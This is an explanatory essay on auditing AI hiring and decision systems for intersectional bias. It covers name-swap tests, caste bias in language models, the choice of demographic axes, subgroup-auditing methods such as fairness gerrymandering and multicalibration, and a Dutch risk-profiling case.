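None of these audits observed race directly. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type. It suits software that works from photographs, and it is close to "color", which Title VII lists separately from race. But it is a rough measure, because three of the six Fitzpatrick types can describe people whom others see as white, which leaves only three for most of the world. The programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women, but the audit can't show that skin tone caused those errors. Skin type may accompany other differences, and Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the programs may have been less accurate on face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in their training photographs.

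Names carry even more unintended information. The Black men's names in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment included Abdul, which also suggests a religion. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%, reversing the result for race. Part of the apparent racial bias was therefore a response to how common the names were. This casts doubt on the finding that white men did better than Black men in all 27 tests. The gap between Black men and Black women is more reliable, because their names were already about equally common.

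A name also has to convey the intended identity to the model. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether it did, so some of the small gaps they found could be due to the models missing the cue. Keita and colleagues strengthened the cue by adding pronouns, memberships and languages. Four models then identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell. So comparing Black with white candidates in that experiment often meant comparing a candidate whose race the model recognised with one whose race it did not.

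Richer cues create a different problem, because the added descriptions can themselves affect the result. Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "technical" and the women with words such as "understanding", because people often describe candidates that way. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the adjectives and other descriptions accounted for the rest.

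Swapping names applies the "but for" test to a model, so it is good evidence of whether the model treats people differently because of their names. It is weak evidence of disparate impact, because real applicants differ in more than their names. A model that ignores names but marks applicants down for gaps in employment could still reject more women than men. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés were more likely to contain "cared" or "volunteered" and men's were more likely to contain "repaired" or "competed". An employer whose software passes a name-swapping test still needs the selection rates of its actual applicants to check for disparate impact.

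Relying on names also affects which axes researchers study. A name can signal gender and often race, but not disability. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020 in which employers discriminated against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as they did against ethnic minorities. To test ChatGPT for bias against disabled people, one team added a disability-related award to a résumé. ChatGPT ranked the résumé with the extra award first only a quarter of the time.

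## How can the framework guide the choice of axes for a new system?

Most of the audits described so far compared race and gender, partly because a name can signal both. Someone testing a new system needs a better reason for choosing axes. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) write in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* that race and sex were the relevant axes for Crenshaw because she was studying how the laws on race and sex discrimination had failed Black women. Developers should likewise start from what they know about a system's setting, then run experiments to decide which group labels to use.

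The first half of this advice comes from Crenshaw, who ran no experiments. Wang and colleagues added the second half after finding that knowing the setting was often not enough to predict which labels would work best. They were also responding to a gap in their field. Of 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms, 16 presented methods that could handle more than two groups, and only seven reported results for more than one axis.

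### Experiments with census data

Wang and colleagues used 2018 US census data from California to train an ordinary neural network and five algorithms meant to make predictions fairer. Each model received facts about a person, including group labels, and predicted an outcome such as whether the person had a high income or a commute longer than 20 minutes.

To measure fairness, they looked at the people in each group who really had the outcome and averaged the probabilities that the model gave them. Write pᵢ for the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ = 1 if that person has the outcome. Then, for any group g:

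TPR(g) = the average of pᵢ over everyone in g with yᵢ = 1

The fairness gap is the largest difference in true positive rate (TPR) between any two groups. If a model gives high earners in one group an average probability of 0.80 and high earners in another 0.65, the gap between them is 0.15.

The first experiment concerned the label "Asian Pacific Islander", which dates from the late 1960s, when campaigners inspired by the Black civil rights movement wanted to unite very different communities. Wang and colleagues trained each model on the same people with three sets of labels: one group for all Asians and Pacific Islanders, two separate groups, and more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They always compared the finest groups when testing fairness.

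The finest training labels did not always do best, even though the test used the finest groups. For travel time, the smallest gap for any model was 0.03, and it came from an algorithm that used two groups in training.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model may overfit small groups, learning accidents of the few people it has seen, or some groups may be so similar that the model does better by learning about them together. These reasons are connected. Suppose a model has to estimate the share of people in a small group who have high incomes, and the true share is about half. With data on only 30 people, its estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. If it pools them with 270 people from other groups, chance adds only about 3 points of error, but the estimate is now biased towards the other groups' rate. Pooling still tends to be more accurate as long as the small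 group's true rate is within about 10 points of that rate.

Combining axes shrinks the groups further. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), developers therefore cannot simply treat every combination as a new group.

The experiment shows that coarser labels can help, but developers can't use it to decide which labels to use elsewhere. Wang and colleagues treated a long journey to work as the favourable outcome, which they admit is contrived. They also varied how finely they divided one axis rather than which axes they included, though they suggest that developers could compare combinations of axes in the same way.

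### The "Other" category

Census forms have an "Other" category for people who do not fit any of the named races. The category is less mixed than its name suggests. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose it also said in a separate question that they were Hispanic. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of handling this category in training: keeping it as a separate group, giving each member the racial label of the most similar person outside it, and leaving its members out. They compared how accurate the predictions were for people in the category.

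Keeping the group separate was often best for predicting employment, as one would expect from its history, but relabelling its members worked better for two of the algorithms when predicting income. Two algorithms also could not make predictions for a group that was left out of training.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't justify relabelling people. Wang and colleagues warn developers not to let software relabel people without human oversight, because it might label a non-binary person as a man or a woman, for example.

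### Learning about Black women from other groups

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model needs data on Black women to make good predictions about them. They trained the ordinary network on one race-sex group at a time, using the same number of people from each group, and tested it only on Black women. The score in the table is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random Black woman who has the outcome above a random Black woman who does not. Guessing would score 50.

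| Outcome | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
| Travel time | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

The choice of training group made little difference for income, but for travel time, a model trained on white men did much worse than one trained on Black women. Most of the other differences are small compared with the margins of error.

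The researchers then trained models on the best mixture of Black men and white women, and checked whether swapping in some Black women improved the predictions. It barely helped for health coverage, so the models could learn nearly everything useful about Black women from people who shared their race or sex. It did help for travel time, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women, though Wang and colleagues call these results somewhat noisy.

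A label that adds little in training can still reveal unequal treatment in testing, so a developer predicting income still needs to look at Black women separately, despite the result in the income row. The score in that row measures only how well the model ranks Black women against one another, so it would not change if the model cut every Black woman's predicted probability by the same amount. When Wang and colleagues compared the four race-sex groups on the same income data, the ordinary network had a fairness gap of 13.9 percentage points.

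### Training labels and evaluation labels

Wang and colleagues give different advice for training and evaluation. For training, developers should try several groupings and keep the one that works best. For evaluation, they should usually compare the finest groups that the data allow and show the uncertainty for small groups. They can report larger groups as well. If an expert thinks the data lack an important axis, developers should consider collecting more labels.

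Coarse labels do more damage in evaluation than in training. Suppose an employer selects 450 of 900 Chinese American applicants and 20 of 100 Hmong applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, but the combined rate for "Asian" applicants is 47%. If training a model on the coarse label caused this gap, an evaluation that measured each group separately would still reveal it, but one that used the coarse label would not.

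Even an evaluation that uses fine-grained groups can miss disparities if it reports only the largest gap. True positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give the same gap as rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, although the middle group fares very differently. On the income data, four of the five fairness algorithms cut the gap between race-sex groups to between 2.8 and 6.7 points, but under all five, the group with the most high earners still ranked above the group with the fewest. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such rankings too, because small disadvantages add up for people who face many systems biased in the same direction.

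The advice on training labels is harder to apply to hiring in the United States. Wang and colleagues assume that a model may use group labels, but an employer that gave applicants' race to its screening model would invite a claim of disparate treatment. They also expect fine-grained labels to help more when developers adjust a finished model, for example by giving each group its own cut-off, but Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. The law does not stop employers from comparing selection rates afterwards, so the advice on evaluation is more useful to them.

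Experiments also cannot determine which groups to evaluate. The travel-time algorithm that used two labels was the fairest only in the sense that it had the smallest gap between the Asian and Pacific Islander groups Wang and colleagues chose to compare. Another model might have had the smallest gap between disabled and non-disabled people. Someone has to use knowledge of the setting to choose the groups before an experiment can show which training labels are best.

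### Wang's revision

Wang (2025) returns to the problem of knowing the setting in *Identities are not Interchangeable*. Technical researchers often write formulas in which a letter can stand for any protected characteristic, and apply a method designed for one axis to all the others. Wang asks them to justify this each time. One well-known test took stereotypes such as the idea that women should not work in science and applied each one to every group. It therefore treated "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, which it is not. Another test compared people over 60 with younger people, although the main US law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over.

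Wang adds that researchers often choose an axis because they happen to have labels for it. Reviewers once asked Wang's team to repeat a race test for disability, but the test relied on names, which do not reveal disability.

Groups within an axis can also need different treatment. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be useful in an evaluation, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Disability is so varied that one figure for all disabled people may hide harm to some of them. Wang suggests interviews to find this harm.

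The later paper also changes the advice on evaluation. Instead of comparing as many groups as the data allow, developers should use the labels relevant to the task, and combine axes when they have a specific reason to expect an interaction. Wang's example is a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra:

- Gender matters because the chatbot should treat boys and girls alike.
- Race matters for the same reason, but pupils may also learn better from word problems that fit their culture and language, so identical treatment may not be best.
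- Age matters because the chatbot must suit teenagers without talking down to adults.
- Learning ability is probably the most relevant axis of all.
- Sexual orientation and marital status can probably be left out.

This keeps the list short, but it depends on the developer having the right suspicions, and the hiring audits showed how hard it is to guess which group will do worst. A reasonable compromise is to use knowledge of the setting to choose a few axes, then check every combination of them, whether or not anyone expects a problem.

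### Caste and religion in India

American lists of axes do not transfer well to India. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indian communities. They compiled seven axes from these interviews and other research: caste, gender, religion, ability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation.

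Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit. Dalits, whom others long treated as untouchable, make up about 17% of India's population, and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples, about 8%. The government classifies most Dalits as Scheduled Castes and most Adivasis as Scheduled Tribes. A third official category, Other Backward Classes, covers about another 40%. Everyone else belongs to the "general" category.

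The clues to someone's group also differ from place to place. In American cities, a postcode often indicates race because of past segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone is a weaker sign of caste in India than it is of race in the United States. Some clues change meaning even within India. One interviewee said that a motorbike was a nuisance in Mumbai, but in a village it marked its owner as the richest person there.

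Copying a fix from abroad can fail for similar reasons. Police in eight Indian states used a Western facial recognition system that one company retrained on photographs of Indian film stars. This made the training data more Indian, but film stars are mostly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting models to local groups can be "window dressing" if the people those models affect have no way to challenge them.

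In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models treat caste and religion as Sambasivan's interviewees feared. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When they asked for a birth story that mentioned caste, general castes' share of the stories exceeded their share of the state's population by 34 to 54 percentage points. Asking for "another" or "a different" story changed the mix of castes, sometimes too far in the other direction. Hindus remained overrepresented in three of the four states however the researchers worded the request.

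More recent models also show caste bias, but the amount varies. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), models answered questions that hinted at a person's group without naming it. When the text did not contain enough information to answer, average caste bias in models with downloadable weights was 0.60, the highest of any axis, on a scale where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, caste bias was close to zero. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models rated possible marriage partners. Most gave higher ratings to matches within a caste, and when an upper-caste person was seeking a partner, ratings fell from Brahmin candidates, at the top of the caste order, down to Dalit candidates. Qwen, a Chinese model, rated the castes almost equally.

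The language of the test matters too. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested models on groups in the state of Goa. A score of 50% meant no preference for stereotypes. On caste, five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% in English, but three of them scored 44% to 52% in Konkani, the local language.

These tests give different results on how much religion matters. Hindu dominance was more persistent than caste dominance in the GPT-4 Turbo stories, but in *IndiCASA* (2025), a test of stereotypes, most models showed less bias on religion than on caste or disability. These results are reasons to include caste and religion in a hiring test, but they don't predict its result, because none of the tasks involved hiring.

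### A résumé-screening tool in two countries

Suppose a company uses a language model to score résumés for junior programming jobs in Ohio and in several Indian states, and interviews the top tenth of applicants in each country. The company can choose its axes by answering questions like those reconstructed earlier from Crenshaw's articles, and then checking what data it can get.

The choice of axes should begin with the decision being made and its history. Here, the decision is who gets an interview. In the United States, the record of exclusion by race and sex at work is a reason to include both, and field experiments showing that employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants are a reason to add age and disability. In India, the history of caste is a reason to include caste. *Making the Elite* (Shukla, 2022) followed graduates of an elite Indian college into their first jobs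 and found that those from disadvantaged castes earned 11% less than comparable classmates. Application reading, written tests and group debates together explained only about a tenth of that gap. Almost all the rest arose between the personal interview and the job offer. Interviewers asked about family background, neighbourhood and hobbies, which in this educated elite reveal caste much more reliably than a surname does.

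Shukla's result suggests that the company might find a small caste gap at the résumé stage, at least among elite graduates. That wouldn't justify dropping caste, and the company should look harder for a gap if it later uses the model to score interviews. The history may also concern people who never apply. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model can look fair among the people it scores while an earlier step unfairly keeps others out. Sambasivan and colleagues report that half of India's population, mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis, had no internet access. If the company accepts only online applications, it should add rural residence as an axis and compare applicants with the pool of qualified graduates.

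The next step is to check the law. In Ohio, the company should if possible test all five Title VII characteristics, as well as age and disability. Wang writes that Indian law protects people against caste discrimination but has no specific protection for age. Shukla explains that India reserves 49.5% of public-sector jobs for disadvantaged castes, but private employers have no such quotas. The company would need an Indian lawyer to say which protections apply to private hiring. It can use the law to add axes to the list, but it shouldn't drop an axis because the law omits it, since a model can reject older Indian programmers even if no statute protects them.

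The company then has to work out how the model could cause harm. Removing names would not be enough. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study set in Singapore, signalled ethnicity and gender on anonymised résumés through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Tamil woman's résumé might mention classical Indian dance and singing at a temple, which also suggest a religion. If the model reads graduation dates, it can infer age. If it rewards polished English, it may penalise poorer applicants in India, where only about 10% of people understand the language. The company should keep language on the list unless it can show that the model requires no better English than the job does. It can remove skin tone if the model processes only text, but should restore it if applicants have to send a photograph or video.

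The table shows the candidate axes that result, and what might change the company's mind about each.

| Axis | Ohio | India |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Include | Include |
| Race or ethnicity | Include, with finer groups where numbers allow | Add ethnicity if people from the north-eastern states apply, since they face discrimination elsewhere in India |
| Caste | Add if many applicants have South Asian backgrounds | Include, starting with the official categories |
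| Religion | Include | Include |
| Age | Include, divided at 40 | Include if the model can infer age |
| Disability | Include | Include |
| Class and language | Add if the model rewards expensive schools or unpaid internships | Include |

Caste appears in the Ohio column because people can carry caste prejudice abroad. Seth and colleagues cite a California case against the technology firm Cisco as an example. In each country, the company should also combine the axes whose histories are most closely connected, which are race and sex in Ohio and caste and sex in India. For India, Sambasivan and colleagues follow the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar in treating caste and the subordination of women as linked.

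### Getting the data without exposing applicants

Analyzing some of these axes requires information that applicants may not want to give. In Ohio, the company can invite applicants to state their race and sex, and keep the answers from recruiters and the model. It generally cannot ask about disability before making an offer. In India, a question about caste could put off the applicants it was meant to protect, and a leaked answer could affect someone for life. Wang raises a similar concern about sexual orientation, because in some countries people who disclose it risk persecution.

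Invented résumés avoid much of this problem. The company can give the model pairs of résumés that differ only in a surname, a temple or a student society, without learning anything about a real person. This works for sexual orientation as well as caste. But it tests only the clues the company thought of and, like any name-swapping test, it can't replace measuring the selection rates of real applicants.

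The company could instead guess real applicants' groups from their names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) asked models to sort Indian names into the four official categories. Gemini 3 Flash was right 74% of the time for landowners in Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, but only 57% of the time for village leaders in Rajasthan. For Scheduled Castes, it was right 97% of the time in Bihar and 48% in Rajasthan. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports the same contrast between the two states.

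Wrong guesses about caste tend to hide discrimination. Suppose a company interviews one of two equal-sized groups at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the other. If a quarter of each group is mislabeled, the measured gap is only 10 points. An audit based on names could therefore find a caste gap in Bihar and miss an equally large one in Rajasthan. Guessing also overrides the choice of applicants who preferred not to state their caste. Dasanaike's results also show that a model, or a recruiter using a chatbot, can still infer caste after the caste field is deleted.

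A better option may be to ask a small sample of volunteers. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) found that models trained with group labels for as few as 3% of people were about as fair as models trained with labels for 20%, though slightly less accurate. However, the method used a second model to infer the missing labels, so fewer people had to disclose their group, but the rest still had it inferred. A small sample is also less useful for evaluation. If 3% of 10,000 Indian applicants volunteered, and they resembled the population, only about 25 of the 300 would be Dalit women.

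The company therefore has to weigh each label separately. For sex, the risk of asking is low and the label is useful almost everywhere. For caste, an outside auditor could collect answers from volunteers and give the company only totals. If even that would endanger people, as it might for sexual orientation, the company should rely on invented résumés and interviews with volunteers, and admit that it does not know the selection rates.

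### Testing, and changing the list

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran a test much like the one the company would need in India. They had four models with downloadable weights score résumés for 14 Indian jobs, and compared the scores for surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes with those for other surnames. Overall, they found no significant difference. They describe earlier results as mixed. Zaveri and Shah found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while Rao and colleagues found no significant effect when they changed the names in interview transcripts.

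Some individual scores did differ sharply. DeepSeek gave a surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor, a surname the researchers associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. Another model gave the higher score to the surname the researchers counted as disadvantaged, with 78 for Sneha Yadav and 55 for Sneha Jha. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, so the gaps may be chance extremes rather than evidence of caste bias. Even so, a scoring tool is unreliable if its score changes by 40 points when only the name changes.

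If the company got the same overall result, it should not yet remove caste from the list. Surnames such as Singh and Das are shared across castes, so the models may not have linked the names to a caste. The company could repeat the test with clearer surnames, and with the schools, languages and hobbies that its applicants mention. It should also check caste and sex together, because opposite effects for men and women could cancel out. If none of these tests showed a gap and the volunteers' selection rates were similar, the company could reasonably test caste less often, but it should test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the type of job.

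The company should add axes to its list when a result is surprising. If Dalit women from one state did badly and Dalit women elsewhere did not, the company could check whether language or the choice of college explained the difference. It could also replace the four official categories with finer ones in that state. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, so the company could not train a model on all of them, but it could examine the few that were common among its applicants.

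## Can an algorithm find the groups that matter without a list of axes?

An algorithm can find combinations of characteristics that nobody thought to test, but someone first has to choose which characteristics it may combine. The company in the résumé example chose its axes from each country's history and then tested their combinations. In subgroup auditing, a program searches many overlapping groups and reports the ones a model treats most differently. This reduces the need to predict which group will do worst, which was difficult in the hiring audits.

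### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use "fairness gerrymandering" for a model that looks fair on each group in a short list but treats some combination of them badly. The term comes from American politics, where gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to control who wins. Their example is the extreme case of the hypothetical employer, which selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. Fairness gerrymandering can happen by accident, and they found similar patterns when they applied standard methods to real data.

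Kearns and colleagues search only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from people's protected characteristics, such as "Black women over 40". They limit the search because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong, so no such model could be fair to every conceivable group.

They then score each group. Write α for the group's share of the population and β for the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. A model passes if, for every group in the search,

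α × β ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the user picks. Black women made up 25% of the hypothetical employer's applicants, and it selected 30% of them against 50% overall, so their score is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The same gap in a group that is 1% of the population scores only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. At a tolerance of 0.01, the first group fails the test and the second passes.

A group that is 1% of the population can never fail at that tolerance, because no gap can exceed 100 percentage points. A model could reject every member and still pass. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* used the same tolerance, 0.01, when training models on four of its five census datasets, with a version of the criterion based on false positive rates.

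The score measures the share of all people whom the gap affects. Among 400 applicants, a score of 0.05 means 20 people, which is the difference between the 30 Black women the employer selected and the 50 it would have selected at the overall rate. A 1% group would have four members, and a score of 0.002 would mean less than one person. Kearns and colleagues discount small groups because estimates about them are unreliable, which is a reasonable concern with a group of four.

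But the criterion multiplies a gap by the group's share of the population however much data there is. Among 100,000 applicants, a 1% group has 1,000 members. Chance would typically move its selection rate by only about 1.5 points, so it could not plausibly explain a gap of 20 points, but that gap would still score only 0.002. People with several disadvantages at once, whom Crenshaw placed at the bottom in her basement analogy, often belong to small groups, so the criterion gives them the least weight.

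Newer methods treat small groups differently. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, so a 20-point gap among 1,000 people would count almost in full. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness on each single axis and on large enough combined groups. It leaves out very small groups because equal results for a few people in the data do not guarantee equal results in the wider population.

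### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a model that meets the criterion through a game between two opposing programs. The Learner optimizes for accurate predictions, and the Auditor searches for unfairness.

1. The Learner trains a model that makes as few errors as it can.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the highest score.
3. If that score is above the tolerance, the Auditor adds a penalty for the group's gap.
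4. The Learner trains another model, this time minimising its errors plus the penalties so far. The Auditor then searches again, looking at the average behaviour of all the models to date.

The final system keeps the models from every round and picks one at random for each decision. Two applicants with identical qualifications could therefore get different answers, which an employer would struggle to justify to the rejected applicant.

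Kearns and colleagues tried this on 1,994 American communities, using 122 facts about each to predict whether its rate of violent crime was in the top 30%. A model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. Their most accurate mixture was wrong about 12% of the time, and its worst group scored 0.025. Removing the unfairness the Auditor could find raised the error rate to about 21%. They trained and tested on the same data, so the method might do worse on new communities. The groups were also sets of places rather than people, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would treat Black women who apply for a job.

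The Learner used all 122 facts, including those about race, which would be legally risky for an American employer. But the employer could run the Auditor without the Learner, because the Auditor does not require the hiring model to take race as an input.

### Why the search is hard

Calculating one group's selection rate is easy, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. In the census data used in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, four protected attributes produced 1,229 groups, and twelve produced about 56 million.

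Kearns and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work on every dataset. Their proof connects finding a group that the model treats unequally with predicting the model's decisions. Suppose someone knows only each applicant's race and sex, and tries to guess whom the hypothetical employer selected. Always guessing "rejected" would be right half the time. Guessing "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else would be right 60% of the time, because the employer treated Black women differently. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than always guessing the same outcome points to a group that the model treats unequally.

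Finding a group that is treated unfairly is about as hard as finding a good prediction rule. Under assumptions that most computer scientists accept, no fast method can always find such a group, even when groups are defined by rules as simple as "Black and female and over 40". This result is about the worst case, and fast methods often work well on real data. But when a fast method finds no unfairly treated group, it may have missed one.

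*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* gives evidence that this matters in practice. It compares a slower search with GerryFair, the program that Kearns and colleagues released, on Californian census data. The slower search consistently found groups with larger disparities in outcomes, such as rates of high income. GerryFair could therefore pass a model that breaks the chosen tolerance. A positive result from a fast search deserves more trust than an all-clear, because anyone can confirm a positive result by calculating that group's rate.

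Fixing a model doesn't require a separate correction for every group. When the same researchers trained models, they never had to add penalties or limits for more than 47 groups to bring the millions of others within tolerance on the training data. On new data, the worst group usually exceeded the tolerance by less than 50%.

### Multicalibration

A model can also treat part of a group unfairly by ignoring differences within the group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score. The score may be right on average, but it hurts the members who would repay.

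Suppose 100 people from one neighbourhood apply for loans and 40 of them would repay. The lender gives all 100 a score of 0.4 and requires at least 0.5 for a loan. The scores are calibrated, meaning that 40% of people with a score of 0.4 would repay. But the lender has ignored how long each applicant has been in the same job.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Lender's score | Accurate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
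| Five years or more in the job | 50 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Less than five years | 50 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With accurate scores, the lender would approve the first 50 applicants instead of nobody. A model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every group in a chosen family, up to a small tolerance. If the family includes "people from this neighbourhood with five years in the job", the lender can no longer give them a score of 0.4. A program fixes a model by finding a group and a score where the predictions are wrong, correcting them, and repeating. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this need not reduce the model's overall accuracy.

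Multicalibration makes scores accurate for each group, but it does not make selection rates equal. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example about weather forecasting. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on those shares of days. The first city's mayor could complain that the forecast was too high on the days that stayed dry, but nobody could have predicted which days those would be.

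The comparison is less reassuring for hiring, because the data come from people's judgments. If managers have underrated Black women's work, a multicalibrated model that predicts managers' ratings will predict the unfair ratings accurately. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they aim to prevent discrimination that a model adds while learning, not discrimination already in the data.

Covering more groups takes little extra data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amount of data needed depends mainly on how small an error the user will accept. When a model predicts only an average, such as a repayment rate, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The number of groups matters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles one part of the requirement.

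Meta has already applied multicalibration to hundreds of its models, using a program described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). Older methods required users to define each group, such as "adults in the US". With MCGrad, users name only the features, such as age and country. The program then divides people by those features and by the model's current predictions, corrects the predictions that are off, and stops when further corrections no longer improve predictions on held-out data.

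In live trials, MCGrad significantly outperformed a standard method of correcting scores on 24 of 27 models. On Meta's internal platform, it reduced calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models. These results are good evidence that predictions improved overall, but they do not show which groups benefited.

### Finding groups where a model fails

Some programs look for groups by starting from a model's errors. *FairTree* (2026) finds parts of the data where a model's performance changes, then describes the people there by their recorded characteristics. If the data included age and region, this kind of search could find a failure that affects only older people in one region, which comparing men with women would miss.

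*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested automatic searches on medical images. The searches exposed performance gaps and found meaningful groups in both artificial and real data, and developers could use those groups to reduce the gaps. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that doctors may be unable to tell what the patients in such a group have in common. Its method ties each group to features that people can interpret. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, combines demographic attributes with contextual ones and ranks the resulting groups by how badly the model performs on them. It retests the same groups after developers have tried to fix the problem, and it leaves groups below a minimum size out of its worst-group figures.

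A Dutch case provides a test on real decisions. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple scoring rule to decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and the government announced €61 million in compensation.

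*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could have found the problem without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law makes hard to collect. The program starts with all students in one cluster and keeps splitting the cluster whose members the rule treats most unevenly. The researchers found the clusters using 80% of the data and checked the differences on the other 20% to guard against chance patterns. They then estimated each cluster's ethnic make-up from national statistics that the program had not used.

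| Cluster, 2014 | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Students in the third cluster were more often in vocational education and tended to live near their parents. The cluster with the most high-risk ratings therefore also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the program helped identify a group that matters.

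But the program had only the three facts that the rule itself used, so its finding that the rule was hard on vocational students living near home mostly described the rule. An auditor would still have needed the national statistics to learn who those students were. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself and that people have to judge what its clusters mean.

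The group with the largest gap also may not be the one that matters most in law. If the rule had rated students of every background high risk equally often within each cluster, it would have given that rating to about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others. By Kearns and colleagues' criterion, the third cluster scores about 0.05 and students with a non-European background only about 0.015. A program that reported only the highest score would therefore have named the third cluster and not the students with a non-European background, the group to which the government apologised.

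### What people still choose

Someone has to choose which attributes a search may use. Kearns and colleagues chose 18 of their 122, mostly about race, and said that others, such as those about gender, arguably deserved protection too. Because the 18 left out gender, their Auditor could not have reported a problem specific to women.

People also choose what kinds of groups count. Kearns and colleagues allowed any group that a weighted sum of attributes could define. Such a group might contain some older Black women and some younger Asian men, and it could be hard to say what barrier they share. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* mainly uses plain combinations such as "women over 60", which are easier to understand but miss more complicated patterns. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that experiments commonly test a fixed collection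 of interpretable groups, though the theory allows infinitely many. Even after these choices, it can be unclear when to stop combining attributes, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out.

Subgroup auditing therefore still depends on someone who knows the setting to choose the attributes, but it can check far more combinations of them than a person could.

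### Could an algorithm replace racial categories?

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, propose letting an algorithm work out the categories. They object that official racial categories are unstable and come from a history of ranking people. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, born in India, because he was not white, even though it accepted that he was Caucasian. The racial labels in the COMPAS dispute came from a Florida sheriff's office, and few people asked how the office had assigned them.

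In their view, this leaves designers with a dilemma. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses racial categories helps to keep those categories alive. They suggest inferring "race-like" groups from segregation instead:

1. Collect facts about people's appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up these facts for each neighbourhood.
3. Find the combination of facts that differs most between neighbourhoods, using a standard statistical method called principal component analysis.
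4. Score each person on that combination and split people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Use those groups in place of race when testing or correcting a model.

If one side of a city were mostly poor, dark-skinned and born abroad, and the other side the opposite, the method would combine all three traits into one axis. It could do the same with social networks, using data on who knows whom. The groups would change as segregation changed, and they might reveal a segregated community that has no official category. Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the method.

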